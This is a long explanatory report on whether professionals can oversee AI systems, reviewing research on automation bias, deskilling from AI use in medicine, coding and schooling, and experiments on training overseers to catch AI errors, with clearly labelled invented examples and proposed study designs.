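Suppose Leila notices half of the wrong accusations and judges 60% of those correctly, but her workload and her manager let her act on only 30% of her correct judgements. If we treat these steps as independent, which is a simplification, she prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9% of the harm. The council could train her to judge 90% of the cases she notices correctly, or change her job so that she can act on 90% of her correct judgements.

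| | Can act 30% of the time | Can act 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 9% | 27% |
| After the course | 13.5% | 40.5% |

With these invented figures, better conditions help more than the course does, as Green, and Parasuraman and Manzey, would expect. But the course adds 13.5 percentage points under good conditions and only 4.5 under bad ones. Training that seems to fail may therefore have taught people something they couldn't use at work.

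Design and training do compete for money, and for staff time, because Leila's colleagues have to review her flags while she is on a course. Each can also partly replace the other. If a signal reliably finds the errors, Leila needs less practice at finding them herself, although she would need that practice if the signal failed. To find out how much the effect of one depends on the other, researchers would have to give some overseers training, some a better interface, some both and some neither. The accuracy-cue trial couldn't do this because every doctor in it had already had AI training.

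Improving Leila's working conditions is up to the managers who set her quota and buy the software. They may never have heard of automation bias, and they may believe that 60 flags a day is reasonable because she gets through them. Teaching them what overseers need could help the families on her list more than sending Leila on another course.

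## The case that oversight depends on skill in the underlying work

A lighter caseload and a better screen can help Leila, the caseworker, find the right file, but she still has to tell a fraudulent claim from an honest one. People learn that mostly by handling claims, and the fraud program now does much of that work. According to the view in this section, people can check only work they could do themselves, so every task AI takes over leaves them a little less able to oversee it. If that is right, neither a course on AI nor a well-designed screen will be enough in the long run.

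### The ironies of automation

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on factories and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skills that fade without practice. When an experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new temperature by hand, she makes few adjustments and the process settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, then overcorrects, and the temperature swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for several years may have become a beginner again. She also has to take over when something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

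Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge adds that operators develop a working knowledge of the process only by using what they know and seeing whether it works. People who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will not understand much or remember it for long.

Even an operator who only monitors needs these skills. She can call a supervisor, but the supervisor may be out of practice too, and the operator herself has to know what the process should be doing at each moment. The company also installed the machine because it does the job better than she can, so she can't check each decision as the machine makes it. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions.

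A decline in oversight skill can stay hidden for a long time. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that people monitoring automated plants were "riding on their skills" from having once run the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Suppose a hospital has 30 radiologists who all trained before AI and catch 45% of its AI program's errors. Each year two retire, and their replacements, who have always worked with the program, catch 20%. If the newcomers never improve, the team will catch about 37% after five years and 20% after fifteen. No single year's drop would look alarming, and the hospital would have no record of the errors that nobody caught.

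*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in today's data. Companies and researchers can easily see how people use AI with the skills they already have, but not whether newcomers are acquiring those skills.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an article from July 2026, applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI, arguing that the better a system is, the more work people hand over to it and the less they practise the judgement they need to oversee it. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing a missing clause. The article suggests asking whether an overseer could still do the job without the AI, and says that in many cases "the honest answer is no".

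The article cites no study to support that answer. As evidence that the paradox already exists, it points to how quickly AI has overtaken experts on tests of science and programming. AI's progress on these tests doesn't show that the experts have lost any skill. The argument needs evidence that skilled people catch more of AI's mistakes, and that using AI makes people less skilled or stops them from becoming skilled.

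### Skilled people catch more mistakes, but not all of them

The best-known evidence on the value of skill comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

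When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated around 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate these mammograms correctly, but they still got more than half of them wrong.

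Newer studies also find that training protects people. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each trainee saw both sound and misleading estimates and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 21 clinicians who read children's records and decided whether the child might be autistic.

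| Study | Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, breast cases | Early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism | Trainees | 68.8% | 0% |
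| | Fully trained clinicians | 56.3% | 66.7% |

The autism figures differ greatly, but they come from too few decisions to be strong evidence. Working back from the percentages, the trainees' 0% is based on four decisions and the trained clinicians' 66.7% on six.

The advanced trainee radiologists did very well, perhaps because their task was easier than real radiology. They read written descriptions, so someone had already found and described the lump. The misleading estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones. Still, the trainees' confidence in the AI suggests that the advanced group could tell good estimates from bad. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical advanced trainee gave sound estimates a 5 and misleading ones a 1, while the typical early trainee gave sound estimates a 4 and misleading ones a 3.

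Skill also seems to help people reject an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they worked alone and 23% when they saw the AI's mark. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times.

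All of these studies were simulations in which AI errors were far more common than in good clinical software. Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, so their figures don't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. The groups also differed in ways other than skill. An older radiologist may find it easier to contradict a machine because she has more standing and less to lose.

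### Whether experts lose skill when they use AI

Evidence that AI erodes skill comes mainly from one study of colonoscopy, a procedure in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

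Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The system was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

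Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This 6.0-point fall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, or from about 42 per doctor to 73. Doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, points out in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor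 spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope, which can strongly affect what she finds.

The results with AI are also puzzling. In a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. But in the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse, which cancelled out the benefit of the AI. They also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated this benefit because the doctors working without AI in those trials had been using it on other days. But a change in the patients or the pace of work would lower the rates both with and without AI, as happened here.

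Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 28 years. To rule out other influences, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time. If so, the doctors may have lost some vigilance rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma. They might have grown used to a machine that drew a box around anything suspicious, and looked less hard without it. This would matter just as much to patients, but a doctor could probably recover vigilance faster than a lost skill.

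A Japanese study suggests the opposite. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, doctors' detection rates kept improving even when they worked without AI. But in the same data, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may be distracting doctors with tiny growths that matter less. The Polish study showed no fall in detection of advanced adenomas, so a doctor's overall detection rate may not be a good measure of the skill that patients most need.

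In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cites only the Polish study as evidence that doctors lose unaided skill. He concludes that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance wherever hospitals introduce AI, but it doesn't show that experts generally lose their skill.

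### Whether beginners still acquire the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can teach beginners something new and decide at random who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin did this with 52 software developers, mostly in junior roles. The developers knew Python and had to complete two short tasks using a library of ready-made code that they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

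Developers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had worked by hand scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which developers also have to do when they check code written by AI. Those who worked by hand had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably how they learnt.

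How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who left the coding to the AI typically scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, typically scored 65% or more. But the developers chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

The study lasted little more than an hour and tested people immediately, so it can't show whether the gap would have closed after a month on the job. A quiz about a library is also an indirect measure of whether someone can review code. The study's result is still a problem for employers who expect junior staff to supervise AI, because the juniors who relied on AI most learnt least about the code they would have to supervise.

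Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Over four maths lessons, some classes practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, others used a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answer, and the rest had only their books and notes. Pupils then sat an exam without any help.

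| | Marks in practice, compared with books only | Marks in the exam, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

In an experiment at one school, pupils practised maths with either an ordinary chatbot or one that gave hints. Both groups got higher practice marks than pupils without AI, so a teacher who looked only at those marks would have concluded that both chatbots helped. But pupils with the ordinary chatbot had mostly used it to get answers, and they did worse in the exam than pupils without AI. The hints prevented this harm, but pupils who had them did no better in the exam than pupils without AI, despite far higher practice marks. The experiment covered only a few lessons, and its exam tested maths, not the ability to notice a chatbot's mistakes.

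*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved some logic puzzles alone, then some with AI help on request, then some alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheap. But people chose whether to ask, so some may have asked because they were already struggling.

Over longer periods, the effect seems to depend on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers treated a certain pattern in users' practice records as a sign of AI use. Among ordinary users, a stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill. Among users who had qualified for elite contests it did not, and some of those who shifted furthest towards the pattern did better in contests that ban AI. The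 researchers attribute this difference to elite users practising with AI while many others let it do the work for them. If so, contests that ban AI are useful for showing which of two programmers with equally good AI-assisted work has learnt something.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* interprets the experiments in much the same way. In many of them, AI improves performance on the task while people's later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and the result depends heavily on how people use the AI. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale, and experiments covering an hour of coding or a few maths lessons could not show that.

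### Practising without the system

Bainbridge's remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or to give them practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Some operators apparently want to control the process by hand. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to stay for the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

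Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations has to teach general problem-solving strategies, not set responses to particular faults. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of failure in normal work.

Airlines are the usual model for this remedy. The World Economic Forum article says that pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot" and recommends the same for people who work with AI. The rules are looser than that. According to Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses safety alerts and advisory circulars to advise airlines that pilots should keep up their manual skills and keep checking what the automation does. These documents don't set a number of hours.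 US rules do require airlines to have pilots practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator.

Research on pilots suggests that practice should cover thinking as well as handling the controls. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. An overseer of AI relies almost entirely on mental skills like these, so she would benefit from practice in forming her own judgement about a case.

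Orthopaedic surgeons Vaishya and Vaish propose an "AI-off" test for trainees in their field. In selected case conferences and exams, a trainee would examine a fracture, make a diagnosis and plan the operation before seeing the AI's recommendation. She would then explain what the AI had added and where it might be wrong. Examiners would mark her reasons, because agreeing with the AI proves little and disagreeing may be correct.

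They report no results from such tests, and there seems to be no direct evidence for the remedy outside aviation. None of the nine studies at the centre of Sánchez's review tested it. Refresher sessions help people keep other rarely used skills, such as resuscitation, but no machine does the task for those people between sessions.

The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence on whether regular practice without AI preserves skill, because doctors in both studies kept working without AI part of the time. In the Polish centres, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%) without it, which is far more unaided practice than any employer is likely to offer. If AI caused the fall in detection there, working without it almost half of the time did not prevent the fall. In Japan, where half of the rooms had no AI, doctors' detection rates improved. Neither study tested the remedy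 directly by comparing doctors who had regular unaided practice with doctors who had none.

Practicing without AI can also leave some patients worse off. Suppose a clinic switches its AI off one day in ten, and the AI normally raises the detection rate by eight percentage points. For every 1,000 patients, 100 would be examined without AI, and doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer of them. The clinic could avoid this by having the doctor finish her own inspection before switching the AI on for a second look. That would take longer, but it combines practice with the design in which overseers decide before they see the AI's answer.

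Practice teaches people little unless they find out whether they were right. A radiologist can compare her reading with a later biopsy. Ana, the credit officer, will know in a few years whether a customer she approved repaid the loan, but she will never know whether a customer she refused would have repaid. Her bank could have her judge old applications that it approved, but these would teach her more about recognising bad loans than about recognising wrong refusals, which are the errors that hurt freelancers.

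### Learning to spot failures without learning the job

If overseers need full command of the work, organisations will struggle to find enough of them. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) also allows for overseers who learn to detect AI failures without being experts in the task. In a hospital, for instance, one person could watch how a diagnostic system behaves across all patients while doctors judge the individual results.

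Oversight without skill in the underlying work could plausibly succeed, because checking is often easier than doing. Tom, the library assistant, can look up whether a book exists without having read it. Someone who knows nothing about loans can notice that refusals of freelancers doubled overnight, or that the software gives two different answers to the same application. She may notice sooner than Ana, who sees one file at a time and forms a view on each.

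Bainbridge's paper also contains some support for this idea. Bainbridge cites research in which simple pictures were enough to train people to recognise some kinds of fault from the look of the control panel, but adds that this training did not prepare them for unknown faults or for choosing what to do next. In Bainbridge's view, a monitor needs either special training or a special display to know what correct behaviour looks like. This leaves open how much of the operator's full skill a monitor needs.

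Much of the disagreement is probably about kinds of error. A careful reader with no legal training will catch a reference to clause 14 in a contract that has only twelve clauses. But if the contract lacks a limit on damages, only someone who expects one will notice. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on emissions figures, people likewise caught most of the misspelt numbers but few of the figures that broke the accounting rules. As AI systems make fewer obvious mistakes, the errors that remain may increasingly be ones that only an expert would notice.

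The studies of radiologists don't settle whether oversight depends on skill in the underlying work. They compared people with more and less experience, but gave none of the beginners a course in how AI fails. The experienced radiologists may have done better because they were better at reading mammograms, or because years of working with imperfect tools had taught them when to distrust one.

A better study would separate these two kinds of preparation and give each equal time. Researchers could randomly assign people with no legal background to four groups. One would spend 30 hours drafting contracts by hand, with a lawyer correcting their work. Another would spend 30 hours studying how language models fail and practising on flawed texts from other fields. The third would take half of each course, and the fourth would get no preparation. Everyone would then review the same AI-drafted contracts,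 most of them sound and some with planted errors. The researchers would report results separately for errors visible on the page and errors that take legal knowledge to see.

The table shows what each view would predict for errors that take legal knowledge to catch. The figures are invented, with every group assumed to wrongly reject 10% of the sound contracts.

| Preparation | Share caught if checking needs the skill itself | Share caught if a course on AI failures can replace it |
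|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Drafting contracts | 50% | 50% |
| Studying AI failures | 25% | 50% |
| Half of each | 40% | 50% |

The results from the group that studied AI failures would settle the question. If catch rates within each group have a standard deviation of about 15 points, 35 people per group would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, so the study would be affordable.

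The researchers would need to repeat the test with a different AI model, since a course on one model's failures may not help with the next one. They should also repeat it a year later, because people who no longer draft contracts may forget how. Experienced contract lawyers should review the same contracts too, since 30 hours of drafting is much less practice than a lawyer gets. If both courses left beginners far behind the lawyers, an employer could not replace experienced overseers with graduates of either course, and would have to keep giving junior lawyers contracts to draft.

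## Does training help professionals catch AI errors?

Few employers can give every overseer years of practice in the underlying work, so most will offer a course of no more than a few days. The trainer can tell people that an AI system makes mistakes, or have them work with a system while it makes some. Psychologists in Berlin compared these two methods in the 2000s, using students at a simulated control panel.

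### Warning trainees about failures or letting them happen

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits automatically, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. A computer aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check the aid's work by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so checking the aid took attention away from those tasks.

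All the students spent a first session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. In a second session, they practised with it for an hour. The researchers warned all of them that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout the practice. For the others, it did not report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them every 20 minutes how well they were detecting faults.

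The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| What the aid did | Students who got only the warning | Students who also practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the tenth fault | 80% overlooked it | 18.2% overlooked it |
| Missed the thirteenth fault | 22.2% overlooked it | 18.2% overlooked it |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth | About three quarters followed it | About three quarters followed it |

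Most of the students who got only the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. After that, they did about as well as the others, so they had learnt from a failure at work what the others had learnt in practice. The practice mainly prevented the first mistake, which matters a great deal if that mistake would leave a patient's brain bleed untreated.

The groups were so small that 18.2% is two people. The difference at the tenth fault is too big to attribute to chance, but a larger study might well find a smaller difference.

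Students who had practised with misses also looked up more readings in the minutes before a fault, about 19 a minute compared with 14 in the other group. Gathering more evidence can make a person better at telling a fault from normal operation, not just more suspicious.

### Why practising on one kind of error may not help with another

Practice with missed faults made no difference to whether students caught the aid's wrong diagnosis. Both groups looked up only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify what the aid told them. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis looked up 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it.

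Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their group with the opposite result. Students who got wrong diagnoses from the aid during practice later checked its diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't look around any more than the other students when the aid was silent.

A later experiment with 45 people tested both kinds of practice in a similar simulated control room. Participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, missed faults or diagnosed them wrongly. A week later, they all worked for three hours with an aid that both missed faults and diagnosed them wrongly. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

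One explanation is that the two kinds of error require different habits. An alarm gives a person something to check, but when no alarm sounds, she has to remember to look without a prompt. Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is taking silence as a sign that all is well. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, likewise treat wrong advice and missing advice as separate problems.

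The students may also have drawn a sensible conclusion from their practice, in which the alarm failed twice but every diagnosis they received was correct. They learnt to distrust the alarm and had no reason to distrust the diagnoses. A hospital could cause the same problem by training its radiologists only on bleeds that its program had missed. They might get better at searching scans the program passed as normal, but no better at overruling it when it marked a harmless calcium deposit as blood.

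Telling people about an aid's errors can still affect how they use it, as it affected commission errors in the study of flight crews by Skitka's group. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment in which people searched for underwater mines with an automated aid. Those who knew how often the aid raised false alarms trusted it more than those who did not. Their response criterion stayed about the same whether the aid raised few false alarms or many, while the uninformed group's criterion shifted with the aid's false alarm rate. Giving people an accurate rate may therefore do more to keep their judgement steady than to make them suspicious of the aid.

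### What a first wrong diagnosis changes

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested practice on wrong diagnoses with more people. The researchers gave a similar spacecraft task to 88 engineering students, each of whom had passed a test of finding faults by hand. They told all the students that the aid was good but not perfect and that they should always check it. The aid then diagnosed either five or twenty faults correctly before it got the last one wrong. For half of the students, it had also given one wrong diagnosis at the start.

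| | Followed the last, wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 students | 3 of 22 students |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 students | 2 of 22 students |

Overall, 20.4% of students followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the first they had seen, and 4.5% did when it was the second. With 44 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be between about 3 and 29 percentage points.

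Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. This experiment is consistent with that if "prevent" means eliminate, since two students still followed the second wrong diagnosis. But a course that cut such errors by three quarters would be useful to an employer.

The effect lasted for the two hours of the longer sessions. Students who had seen an early failure later looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply, then recovered slowly as the aid got more diagnoses right, but never reached the other group's level. Two hours is weak evidence of how long an overseer would stay careful in a permanent job.

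Far fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2010 experiment than in the 2008 one, where about three quarters did, possibly because the 2010 students first had to prove they could find faults by hand. That would fit the view that oversight depends on skill in the underlying work. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and neither compared people who had passed such a test with people who hadn't.

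Of the eleven students who followed the last diagnosis, six had not looked up everything they needed. Of the five who had, four seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways people make commission errors: they may stop checking, check without taking in what they see, or notice the contradiction and decide that the machine is more likely to be right.

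Telling people to check more addresses only the failure to check. A trainee who looks at a reading without taking in what it means might do better if she had to write down its meaning before deciding. A trainee who defers to the AI probably needs to practise on cases where her own evidence is right, and needs someone to show her afterwards that it was.

### Trained doctors who still followed wrong advice

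A chatbot is harder to check than the Berlin aid because it can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis and has no flow rate to click on. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

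The doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. A randomly chosen half got them unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six recommendations | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
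| Accuracy of the doctor's first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points per affected case. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors didn't affect the participants who never consulted it, those who read the flawed advice lost about 40 points per affected case (28 ÷ 0.7).

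The trial shows that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training reduced the bias, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points on average instead of 14, in which case the course halved the loss. They might have lost 14 too, in which case it had no effect, or less than 14, if the course made doctors more willing to believe ChatGPT.

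The same group had already run a trial comparing doctors with and without the chatbot. The preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors who worked through up to six cases between December 2024 and May 2025. Those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about the same time per case. The trial has since appeared in *Nature Health*, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researchers work.

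Every doctor in this trial had taken the AI training, including those who worked without the chatbot. The 27.5-point difference therefore measures the effect of giving trained doctors access to GPT-4o. The paper concludes that the trial underscores a critical need for AI education, and LUMS describes training in evaluating AI output as essential. Both claims could be true, but the trial didn't test them because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

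In an earlier American trial of 50 doctors, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. Comparing this result with the Pakistani doctors' large gains makes the case for training look stronger than it is. Besides the course, the two trials differed in their doctors and healthcare systems, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

GPT-4o on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, but the doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, told his university that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. An overseer would need to tell in advance which cases these were, and the trial did not test whether the doctors could.

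A more recent study suggests that people are poor at this even right after a lesson on the subject. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Consulting the chatbot made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Compared with the students whose accuracy stayed the same, both groups rated the chatbot's influence on them higher. The students therefore noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was an improvement.

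The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture helped. Some students may have improved simply because they looked at the case a second time.

### Are West Point cadets more careful because of their training?

Governments already expect training to help. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls on states to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?*, which quotes the declaration, found that West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public. It offers some of the only experimental evidence on people in military training.

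Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. The 236 cadets did this in 2025. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022.

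The 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI.

The cadets did have AI in their curriculum, but they also differed from the public in many other ways.

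| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Score on questions about AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The public did barely better on the practice rounds than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to change her answer when another source disagrees. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice results, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

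The study could not adjust for West Point's admissions process, which may favor people who are more careful or more sure of themselves. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited. Officers in training may also care more about identifying aircraft than people filling in an online survey do.

The cadets may also have been more stubborn. They changed their answers about half as often as the public did, whatever the advice (6.5% versus 11.6% of the time). Stubbornness protects people from wrong advice but also keeps them from benefiting from right advice, which can be just as dangerous. According to the study, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

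In the study, the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the rounds, which seems to rule out stubbornness. But this measure appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so someone who was right from the start and had nothing to change would count as having rejected correct advice. The public sample played 702 × 5 = 3,510 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions provided AI advice, which would give about 1,560 rounds with advice, close to the study's count of 1,592.

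The cadets' response to information about the source is better evidence that they used their judgement. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the source had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. The public responded almost identically in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response was sensible and could well come from the academy's teaching, but the study could not show that because it gave everyone the same preparation before the task.

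Comparisons of whole organisations have the same problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS and lists training, processes and policies as influences on automation bias. Armed forces tend to change all of these together, so the effect of training alone is hard to isolate.

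### A trial that randomises the training

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned doctors, officers or other professionals to take a course on AI errors or go without one, then tested both groups with advice that is sometimes wrong. The Berlin experiments came closest, but their participants were students. In Pakistan, the researchers required every participant to be trained. The plan for the first trial, registered as *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, was to recruit doctors who already knew how to use language models, and Qazi and colleagues also recruited such doctors when they tested accuracy cues.

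A trial could settle the matter with four groups. Half of the doctors would take the course, and half of each group would get flawed advice. The effect of the course would be the difference between two losses:

effect of training = points untrained doctors lose to flawed advice − points trained doctors lose to it

Comparing the two losses takes more participants than measuring one, because both are uncertain. In the 2025 trial, 44 doctors were enough to measure one loss to within about six points either way. If scores varied as much in the new trial, the researchers would need about 240 doctors to have an 80% chance of detecting that the course had cut the loss from 14 points to 7. That is a lot for one hospital but manageable for a medical school network that already offers such courses. The untrained doctors could take the course afterwards.

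The groups with sound advice would show whether the course had only taught the doctors to distrust ChatGPT.

### A course built on these results

Radiologists who oversee a program that looks for bleeding in head scans could take a course that uses the hospital's old scans. The hospital has thousands of these, and it knows from later examinations which patients were bleeding.

1. Each radiologist first reads a set of scans without the program. Anyone who struggles gets help with reading scans before going further, because she could not check the program's answers anyway.
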